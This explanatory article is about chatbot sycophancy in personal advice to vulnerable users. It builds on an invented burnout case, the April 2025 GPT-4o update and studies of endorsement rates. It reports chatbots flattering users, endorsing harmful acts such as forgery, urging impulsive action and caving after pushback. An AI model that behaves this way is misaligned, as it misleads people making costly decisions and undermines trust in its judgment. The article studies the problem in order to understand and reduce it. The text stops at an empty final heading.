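# AI advice for vulnerable people: validation, pressure and dependence during burnout, career change and learning

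## People who ask chatbots for personal advice

A chatbot is a program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, mostly for practical guidance, writing and information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Many people also ask chatbots what to do about a job, an illness or a quarrel, and some of them ask when they are exhausted, lonely or short of money. Chatbots tend to agree with the person asking, which matters much more when someone is about to make a decision with serious consequences during a bad week than when they are planning a dinner.

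In an invented case, a payroll officer has covered two vacant posts for four months. Late on a Sunday evening, she tells a chatbot that she dreads Monday, that her manager does not care, and that she wants to resign in the morning. She asks whether she should.

The chatbot could validate her tiredness. Validating means telling a person that their feelings, views or choices make sense, and a reply such as "anyone would be worn out after four months of this" does that without saying whether she should leave the job. It could instead endorse the decision by saying that resigning sounds right and that she deserves better. It could supply facts she may not have: the length of her notice period, whether a doctor could sign her off sick, and how resigning would affect her claim to unemployment benefit, which in many countries is weaker for people who leave by choice. Or it could ask about what her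 message left out, such as whether she has told the manager how bad things are, how long her savings would last, and when she last had a week off.

A good reply might do several of these things, but validating the feeling and endorsing the decision sound alike, and both come across as support. A chatbot could say "you're right to be fed up" or "you're right to go", but only the second endorses a decision that affects whether she can pay the rent.

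The payroll officer's message also contains more than one question. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the subjective questions people ask language models by what the person is seeking: a belief, a normative judgment (a verdict on what is right or fair) or a decision. Whether she is burnt out is a matter of belief, whether her manager has treated her badly calls for a normative judgment, and whether to resign is a decision. Once a chatbot has agreed that she is burnt out and badly treated, advice to wait a month would seem inconsistent with the rest of the conversation.

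### Agreement and its risks

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The term describes a pattern in the replies and doesn't imply a motive. Researchers have measured rather different things under this name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement with false factual claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for users' existing political views, and failure to question how a user frames a request for advice. Personal advice mostly involves *social sycophancy*, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than agreement with a claim that someone could look up.

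Agreement is sycophantic only when it is excessive. If the payroll officer has another offer and six months' savings, and her doctor has told her to stop, "yes, resign" may be the best advice anyone could give her. The same reply is sycophantic if the chatbot has no information on any of these points. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives almost this case as an example of what Claude should avoid: agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

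*Epistemic risk* is the risk that a person ends up with less accurate beliefs, unearned confidence or a weaker ability to correct errors. After a chatbot endorses her view, the payroll officer may be more certain that her manager does not care, although she has learnt nothing new about him. *Dependence* is reliance on a chatbot that the person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own judgment or other people's help. Frequent use alone is not dependence, since someone may ask a chatbot about work every evening and still talk things over with a partner before acting. A pleasant reply can be enough to cause either problem. Neither requires coercion, in which a person acts under threat or because someone has removed the acceptable alternatives.

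### How many people ask

Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used an automated classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. "Should I…?" counted, but requests for objective information or general opinions did not. About 6% of the conversations qualified, or roughly 38,000. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Career questions therefore made up nearly 10,000 conversations, about 1.5% of the filtered sample. People thinking of resigning account for only some of these, because the category also includes questions such as whether to accept a job.

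Other counts differ, largely because they use different definitions. In a later report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output and found that 11% produced guidance, more than 80% of which was personal. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* covered an earlier OpenAI study, which put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations, and its category covers a narrower range of subjects. Even a small percentage of the traffic on a service with a billion users is a great many conversations.

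Shares are higher in surveys because surveys count people, so someone who asked for advice once counts as much as someone who asks every night. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask language models for personal advice. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a nationally representative survey of adults, 31% of regular users used these models for personal or emotional support at least occasionally. Men did so less than women.

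About one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), and use falls sharply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports figures of 20% for adults under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49 and 2% for those over 65. Pew asked all age groups about "emotional support or advice".

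Estimates of how many teenagers ask chatbots for personal advice vary widely with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A few weeks later, RAND, a US research organisation, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used them for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year before and close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. The Jed Foundation (2026), a US suicide-prevention charity, found that nearly a third of some 5,500 school students used AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, though all attended schools enrolled in the charity's own programmes.

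Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, has the figures closest to the payroll officer's kind of question. Among AI users aged 16 and 17, 64% had asked for advice on decisions about their future or goals, and 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Since 92% of that age group use AI in some form, nearly six in ten of all 16- and 17-year-olds have asked it about their future. So far, most children treat AI as an additional adviser. Given a choice of whom to ask about such decisions, 75% of all the children surveyed named a trusted adult and 5% a chatbot.

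### Why they choose a chatbot

People give mostly good reasons for asking chatbots for personal advice. Hopelab, a US organisation that works on young people's wellbeing, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) describes their reasons in some detail, though 30 interviews cannot establish how common each reason is. Interviewees did not want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. They expected that a chatbot would not judge them or later use a secret against them, and they felt understood. They also wanted specific steps to take, whereas parents had offered what one interviewee called a "quick Band-Aid".

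Chatbots are available at night, and usage data show that people turn to them then. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 and found that questions about emotional wellbeing rose in the evening and at night, when most health services are hardest to reach. Closed clinics are probably not the whole explanation, since moods also tend to worsen over the day and people have more time to brood in the evening. Anthropic found that requests to Claude for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. and that conversations about emotional support increase at weekends.

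Anthropic reports that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not afford or get access to a professional. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's advice may be no advice, which is a reason to be careful about simply telling people to ask someone else.

Privacy is a more doubtful advantage. RAND found that 63% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody, which kept it from their parents and doctors but not from the company that runs the service. One of Hopelab's interviewees believed that deleting a chat log made it private. However, ITPro noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users that no legal confidentiality covers what they tell ChatGPT.

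People generally don't go to chatbots for affection. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 participants to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. Participants valued emotional support much more from people, with a Cohen's d of 0.77 (the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, where about 0.2 is usually called small). There was no significant difference for practical advice and new perspectives. If this holds outside the experiment, people mainly want something from a chatbot that is close to what the payroll officer most needs, which is the missing facts and the questions she has not thought of.

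Some want an impartial view too. One young woman told Hopelab that the people around her tended to take her side, so she asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong. A teenage girl in the same study had noticed chatbots "pandering" and saw that this could discourage users from turning to other people, asking, "why would you go talk to somebody who might disagree with you?"

### Vulnerability as a condition

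A *vulnerable user* is someone whose present condition or circumstances make them more likely to accept bad advice, or make following it more harmful. Either can be true without the other. A tired payroll officer may be less likely to question a reply that suits her mood. Her savings don't affect how persuasive the reply is, but they do affect how badly she is harmed if it is wrong. A colleague with the same workload but a partner on a good salary could follow the same bad advice and recover within a few months.

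Under this definition, people move in and out of vulnerability. Three weeks later, after some leave and sleep, the payroll officer may find the same answer glib. Redundancy, bereavement or a new baby can put almost anyone in her position for a while, including people with no diagnosis or history of poor judgment. A fixed list of vulnerable groups would miss many of these people and include others who are able to weigh a chatbot's advice.

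The limited evidence on young people suggests that circumstances influence whether they turn to chatbots as much as character does. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of those who used AI for their mental health, 65% did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Respondents whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times more likely to have used AI this way. Common Sense Media found that 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 would take their feelings to a chatbot before any person, compared with 2% of the happiest children.

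None of these figures can show whether unhappiness leads people to chatbots or chatbots add to the unhappiness. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, says the same of the charity's own data in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Either way, a noticeable share of the people asking for advice are poorly placed to cope with a mistake, which matters more for judging the risk of bad advice than the direction of cause.

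### Why the advice is hard to check

Users can't look up whether personal advice is right, as they could with a date. One reason is that the chatbot has only the user's account. The payroll officer's manager might say that he has asked twice for replacements and been refused, and a friend from the same office might know this. Anthropic found conversations in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's version. The young woman who wanted a neutral opinion faced the same problem, because a chatbot that knows neither party still has only one party's evidence.

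There is also often no right answer to compare the reply with, although experts can recognise dangerous advice. Luettgau and colleagues recruited clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors to grade sample replies for harm, and trained language models to reproduce their grades. One model separated safe from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 70% when it had to pick the exact level on a five-point scale of harm. Such a scale does not address the payroll officer's question, since two experienced career coaches could read her message and disagree about whether she should go.

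The effects of advice also take time to appear. A chat transcript ends before the user acts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Luettgau and colleagues followed up with participants after two to three weeks, long enough to learn whether someone took a suggestion but hardly long enough to judge a change of career. Even if the payroll officer has resigned and is happier a year later, nobody can know whether a month's leave would have helped her as much while letting her keep her job.

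Users form an impression of the advice immediately. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers added that this might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the guidance.

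## Why chatbots agree with users, and how often

Developers train chatbots on people's judgments of their replies, so the impression a reply makes in the moment also influences how chatbots behave later. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference for agreement among the people who judge replies can become a strong tendency to agree in the chatbot.

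### Training on people's preferences

A language model first learns to continue text, a stage called pre-training. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example conversations, each pairing a request with a good reply, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Training on preferences usually comes after that.

Raters first compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, a separate model that scores replies. The chatbot then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters pick agreeable replies slightly more often than other replies, the preference model will tend to score agreeable replies slightly higher, so the chatbot can learn to agree with people without anyone instructing it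 to.

A common formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B. If the scores are equal, raters pick each reply half the time. The larger the gap, the more often they pick the higher-scoring one.

Suppose raters see two replies to the payroll officer who wants to resign in the morning. One affirms her plan, the other asks what she would live on, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters pick the affirming reply 55% of the time, or 11 times in 20, they are close to indifferent, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20.

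Training only for the highest score could make a chatbot drift into strange text that the preference model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, scaled by a weight that sets its strictness. Shapira and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model's probability for each reply is the original probability multiplied by exp(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a score gap of 0.20 becomes exp(2.0), which multiplies the odds of the affirming reply by about 7.4. If the original model gave each reply half the time, the trained one affirms her plan about 88 times in 100 and asks about her savings the other 12.

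The same mild preference among raters has a larger effect the harder the developer trains. Halving the penalty weight to 0.05 turns the even split into 98 to 2, while doubling it to 0.2 gives 73 to 27. The same training would hardly change the replies if the original model already gave one answer 99 times in 100, as it might to a simple question of fact. Personal questions usually have several plausible answers, so preference training can change the reply much more.

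Shapira and colleagues prove that when a chatbot has countless possible replies, training increases agreement if agreeable replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Under strong training pressure, a few very high-scoring agreeable replies can be enough, even if replies that correct the user score better on average. In their experiments, score gaps between agreeing and correcting were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up tested. The experiments concern agreement with false beliefs, but the central result holds for any trait that raters favour.

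Raters could easily favour affirmation by a few points, because they judge only the reply and never see what happens to someone who follows it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

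OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval probably helped make a chatbot too agreeable. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

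OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the updated model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The urging to act on impulse would have mattered most to the payroll officer.

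OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the new signal is a likely but unproven cause.

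Tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later admitted this was the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and the model had been producing replies that were too focused on pleasing them.

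### Agreement before preference training

The episode shows that feedback can make a chatbot more agreeable, but much of this tendency may form earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it shared the user's opinion on contested subjects, and how much social sycophancy it showed in replies to people seeking advice or describing their own conduct.

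On the social test, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training and between about 75% and 84% after fine-tuning on example conversations. However, all three gave up correct answers less often after fine-tuning than before. Preference training then raised one model's social test score by four points and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

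These scores had room to rise. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a model that affirmed users 75% of the time would have ended up doing so about 96% of the time. No increase of that size occurred, so either the preference data for these models barely favoured affirmation or the training on it was light. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that is associated with sycophancy and checked which training data triggered it most strongly. For every model, the top four datasets were collections of example conversations. They conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

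Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Developers take some example replies from existing chatbots, as OpenAI mentions in describing its own training, and a new model that copies a chatbot trained to please raters could develop the same tendency. The three models are also much smaller than those behind the main commercial products. The GPT-4o case is broadly consistent with these results, since examples can establish a tendency to agree and badly weighted feedback can strengthen it.

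After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, hold back models with behavioural faults even when users like them, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. When Anthropic trained newer versions of Claude on relationship advice in 2026, Claude wrote two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This method doesn't rely on the person being flattered to choose the better reply, but the grader may share the faults of the model it is grading.

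### How often chatbots endorse what people do

The most widely quoted measurements come from the first study in a March 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues. They tested 11 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so all these models are now more than a year old.

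The study's main measure, the *action endorsement rate*, is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action divided by the number that explicitly affirm or reject it. If 30 replies approve of what someone did, 10 disapprove and 60 take no clear position, the rate is 75%. GPT-4o sorted the replies into these groups. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on 84% of the clear cases, but on only 49% when they also had to separate tacit approval from neutrality. The main results therefore leave out replies without an explicit position.

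The researchers tested the models on three sets of material. The most relevant to the payroll officer is a collection of 3,027 open requests for personal advice from earlier studies, each with a human answer. Most of these answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and a few came from professional advice columnists. When the human advisers took a clear position, they endorsed the action 39% of the time.

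*Science*'s summary of the paper states that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, as the figures in an earlier version of the paper show. That version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the 11 models endorsed about 87% of actions on average, and none endorsed fewer than 77%. The average is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high, whereas a rate 49% higher than the human one would be only about 58%. The 49% is probably the average of the gaps on the three sets of material, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

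The same counts show how much the rate depends on leaving out unclear replies. The table gives shares of all usable replies to the open advice questions for the human advisers and six of the models.

| Adviser | Explicitly affirmed | Explicitly rejected | No clear position | Action endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
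| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

These chatbots differ from human advisers mainly in how rarely they disapprove. GPT-4o explicitly approved of about one action in five, not many more than the human advisers did, but it scored 91% because it almost never disapproved. Mistral-7B approved slightly less often than people and still scored 77%. Each of the 11 models rejected what the user had done or planned in 2% to 7% of replies, compared with 19% for the human advisers.

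The unclear replies can also do harm. If the payroll officer asks how to word her resignation and the chatbot drafts the letter without comment, it has tacitly accepted her decision. The main measure excludes such replies, but when Cheng and colleagues counted tacit approval as well, the models still endorsed actions more than people did.

The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors had been judged in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases when they had to give only a verdict, and in 56% of the replies that took a clear position when they could answer freely. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top commenter explained that visitors to parks without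 bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

The third set was 6,560 sentences describing potentially harmful acts, taken from another Reddit forum. Examples included forging a supervisor's signature and lying about having sent documents. On average, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

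This is the weakest of the three results. GPT-5 took a clear position on only about 500 of the sentences, so its 57% rate means that it explicitly approved of 4% of all the sentences it answered. The researchers also did not collect human replies for comparison. Many of the sentences are hard to judge without the post around them. In one, for example, the writer mentions only having told someone a name after she begged to know it. Two annotators checked a sample, and one thought 15% of the sentences described nothing that would be harmful to affirm.

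### Reddit as a standard

Much of this evidence uses Reddit users to represent human judgment, and they are not typical advisers. Ranking comments by popularity may reward bluntness, and in one human answer that Cheng and colleagues quote, the commenter calls the person asking selfish and deluded. A friend or a career coach would probably be gentler, and might well approve of more than 39% of what people proposed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, and they do not present the human rate as ideal. They found similar results with paid online workers as judges instead.

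The comparison is fair in one important respect, because Reddit's users, like the chatbots, had only the poster's side of the story. Many of them still concluded that the poster was in the wrong, so one-sided information alone cannot explain why the chatbots so often disagreed with them.

A bigger weakness is that the test includes only posters whom Reddit had blamed, so a chatbot that condemned everybody would get a perfect score. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method, corrects for this by also counting how often a model blames posters whom Reddit had cleared. The researchers also give the model each party's account of the same dispute separately and count how often it clears both. This check relies much less on Reddit's opinion. Unless neither party did anything wrong, a model that clears both is siding with whoever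 is talking.

Some other measures of social sycophancy count a warm tone as agreement. They cover emotional validation, indirect advice, acceptance of the user's framing and positive feedback. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote human replies to posts from the same forum in a more receptive style, one that engages with the other person's view, while keeping their conclusions. The rewritten replies scored higher for sycophancy. Among replies from recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, more receptive replies also scored higher.

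This casts some doubt on the social scores of the three open models, because that test uses several of the same measures. Part of the jump after fine-tuning may come from models learning to be polite. The action endorsement rate should be less sensitive to tone, since it depends on whether a reply approves of the act.

### Anthropic's rates by topic

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations from its 2026 sample in which users asked for personal guidance. An automated classifier, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It classified 9% of the conversations as sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

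Requests for tarot or astrological readings explain the high rate for spirituality. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news article on the findings, reports that Claude sometimes answered these requests by predicting what people hoped to hear. Such conversations made up less than 5% of the total.

Anthropic's text gives no separate rate for careers, one of the two largest topics, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. Relationships, at 12% of conversations, contribute about 3 percentage points to the overall 9%, and spirituality, if it makes up about 4% of conversations, contributes another 1.5. The remaining topics, including careers, would then average about 5%. The rate for careers could be somewhat higher or lower, and a conversation about whether to resign may be more one-sided than one about how to improve a CV.

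The rate of sycophancy was 18% when people objected to what Claude had told them, compared with 9% when they did not. In one conversation, someone asked whether their text messages were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth after the person objected. Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because its training encourages helpfulness and empathy and it has heard only one side. People objected in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, which probably explains some of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations.

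Length may also explain some of it. A conversation counted if it contained sycophantic behaviour, so a longer one gave Claude more opportunities. Relationship conversations averaged 22 turns, according to ThePrint, while those about parenting averaged fewer than seven. For the payroll officer, the risk may be greatest after a sensible first reply. If she answers that the chatbot does not know her manager and adds three more stories about him, it may switch to agreeing with her even though she has told it nothing about her savings.

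### Why 9% and 87% do not conflict

Anthropic's figure of 9% measures something different from the 87% average that Cheng and colleagues found across the models they tested. Anthropic divided by all guidance conversations, including those in which Claude took no position, while Cheng and colleagues divided only by replies with a clear verdict. In their study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an action endorsement rate of 79%, but it explicitly approved of the user's action in only 18% of its replies.

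The criteria also differ. A plain "yes" to someone with good reasons to resign raises the action endorsement rate, but Anthropic's classifier should not count it as sycophantic. If Claude praised a user's writing far too highly without endorsing any action, only Anthropic's measure would count it.

Anthropic also studied later models and whatever its users asked, while Cheng and colleagues chose questions without an objective answer and compared the replies with human ones. Anthropic made no human comparison, so its figures don't show whether a friend would have flattered people in more or less than 9% of the same conversations. Anthropic also used one Claude model to grade others. Staff checked some grades by hand, but a grader that applies the same standard of reasonable support as the models it grades could miss excessive support.

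How often a model agrees with users can depend on how they reach it. Researchers often send questions through an API, a connection meant for other software, whereas most users type into an app or website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave each model the same 1,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts both ways and found different rates of social sycophancy. Figures from API tests are therefore only a rough guide to what people see in an app or on a website.

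### Models of late 2026

More recent models still tend to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the supporting and opposing considerations in each model's first replies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations and, on average, agreed with users and flattered them.

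Many of the people may have been leaning towards a sensible choice, so giving them more reasons for it than against it does not prove that the chatbots agreed too much. It is still a lopsided way to help someone decide, particularly someone who has already gone over the reasons in favour. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the study's ordinary chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so sycophancy does vary between products.

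The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models, and no significant trend on their other measures. Anthropic's report that its newer models are less sycophantic in relationship advice could be right, because a change in one company's models would barely affect a comparison of 102 models. If the industry as a whole has learnt from the GPT-4o episode, the improvement is too small to appear in this comparison.

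## How agreement strengthens a belief

Agreement is evidence only if the adviser would have been less likely to agree had the user been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the agreement should count. Suppose the payroll officer is 60% sure that her manager does not care about the vacant posts, and she asks a candid friend from the same office. The friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right about such things and 30% of the time when she is wrong. If the friend agrees this time, the officer's confidence should rise from 60% to 80%.

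P(right, given agreement) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

In 100 cases like this, she would be right in 60, and the friend would agree in 48 of those. She would be wrong in the other 40, and the friend would agree in 12 of those. The friend would agree 60 times in total, and she would be right in 48 of them, so her confidence should rise from 60% to 80%. If the friend had disagreed, it should have fallen to 30%.

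Now suppose she asks a chatbot that agrees with her 95% of the time, regardless of whether she is right. It would agree in 57 of the 60 cases where she is right and 38 of the 40 where she is wrong. She would be right in 57 of the 95 cases where it agrees, which is still 60%, so its agreement should not change her confidence.

Her confidence will stay at 60% only if she knows how the chatbot behaves. At 60%, the odds that she is right are 3 to 2, and each agreement from the friend multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. One agreement makes the odds 4 to 1 (80%), two make them about 11 to 1 (91%) and three about 28 to 1 (97%). If she gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the friend's and counts three agreeable replies as independent opinions, her confidence rises from 60% to about 97% without her having learnt anything.

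Part of the mistake is counting each agreement as new evidence. The chatbot's replies all rest on the same account, which the payroll officer typed herself. Even the friend's second and third agreements would add little unless the friend had learned something new in between.

Real chatbots are somewhat more selective. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with about half of the Reddit posters whom other users had blamed. If such a model agreed with 95% of people who were right and 51% of people who were wrong, a single agreement should raise the payroll officer's confidence from 60% to 74%. Its agreement would be evidence, though weaker than the friend's. But she cannot know these percentages for the chatbot she uses.

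### Examples that fit the user's guess

When chatbots agree with a user, they usually also give reasons and examples, which the user may reasonably take as new information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models sycophancy as a bias in the chatbot's choice of examples.

The user in their model starts with some evidence, d0, and several hypotheses, each with a probability p(h | d0). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with likelier ones having a better chance of being picked, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and replies with a new observation, d1, drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an observation of the kind she would expect to see if h* were true. She revises her beliefs in the same way in both cases:

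p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With the unbiased chatbot, she gets closer to the truth as observations accumulate, provided the truth is among her hypotheses. Batista and Griffiths prove that an exchange with the sycophantic chatbot leaves the average probability of each hypothesis unchanged. This average covers all the guesses users might name and all the examples the chatbot might offer, so users as a group learn nothing.

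Each user, however, keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess, so she becomes surer of it. If a large group all started 60% sure of a view and talked to the chatbot for long enough, about 60% would end up almost certain of it and 40% almost certain of the opposite, whether or not the view was true. This can happen without wishful thinking, since the user's only error is to assume that the chatbot drew its examples from the world at large.

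Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, typed their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first round, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences.

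Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version offered sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's guess, so someone who had guessed "going up by two" might see 8-10-12. The disconfirming version offered sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. The third version took random even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the participant had guessed. The default version was GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences. The fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about sequences. The table gives the results for the first four.

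| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those who used the one designed to confirm their guesses. More than nine in ten of the default chatbot's users failed to find the rule, and its users on average finished slightly more confident than they started. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they became much less confident, which was appropriate because their guesses kept proving wrong.

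The results for confidence are firmer than those for discovery. The confirming and disconfirming versions differed greatly in confidence (Cohen's d = 1.04), but their difference in discovery could have been due to chance. The default chatbot did significantly worse on discovery than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test. Drop-out was also uneven, with 16% of the random-number group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

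Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because they eliminated fewer wrong rules. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "going up by two" but still fits "going up in equal steps". A random set of even numbers is likely to disprove both.

The main obstacle to finding the rule was more likely the choice of examples than praise. Of the people whose chatbot had instructions to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share in the default group.

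The puzzle took about five minutes and had no stakes, unlike a decision about a job. But the payroll officer could easily be in the same position. If she writes that her manager does not care, the chatbot may list the signs of an uncaring manager, such as unanswered emails and vacancies left unfilled for months. She recognises them all and feels surer. The same signs would fit a manager who has twice asked for replacements and been refused, but she will not notice this unless someone asks what she would expect to see if he had tried.

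### One-sided facts and the appearance of fairness

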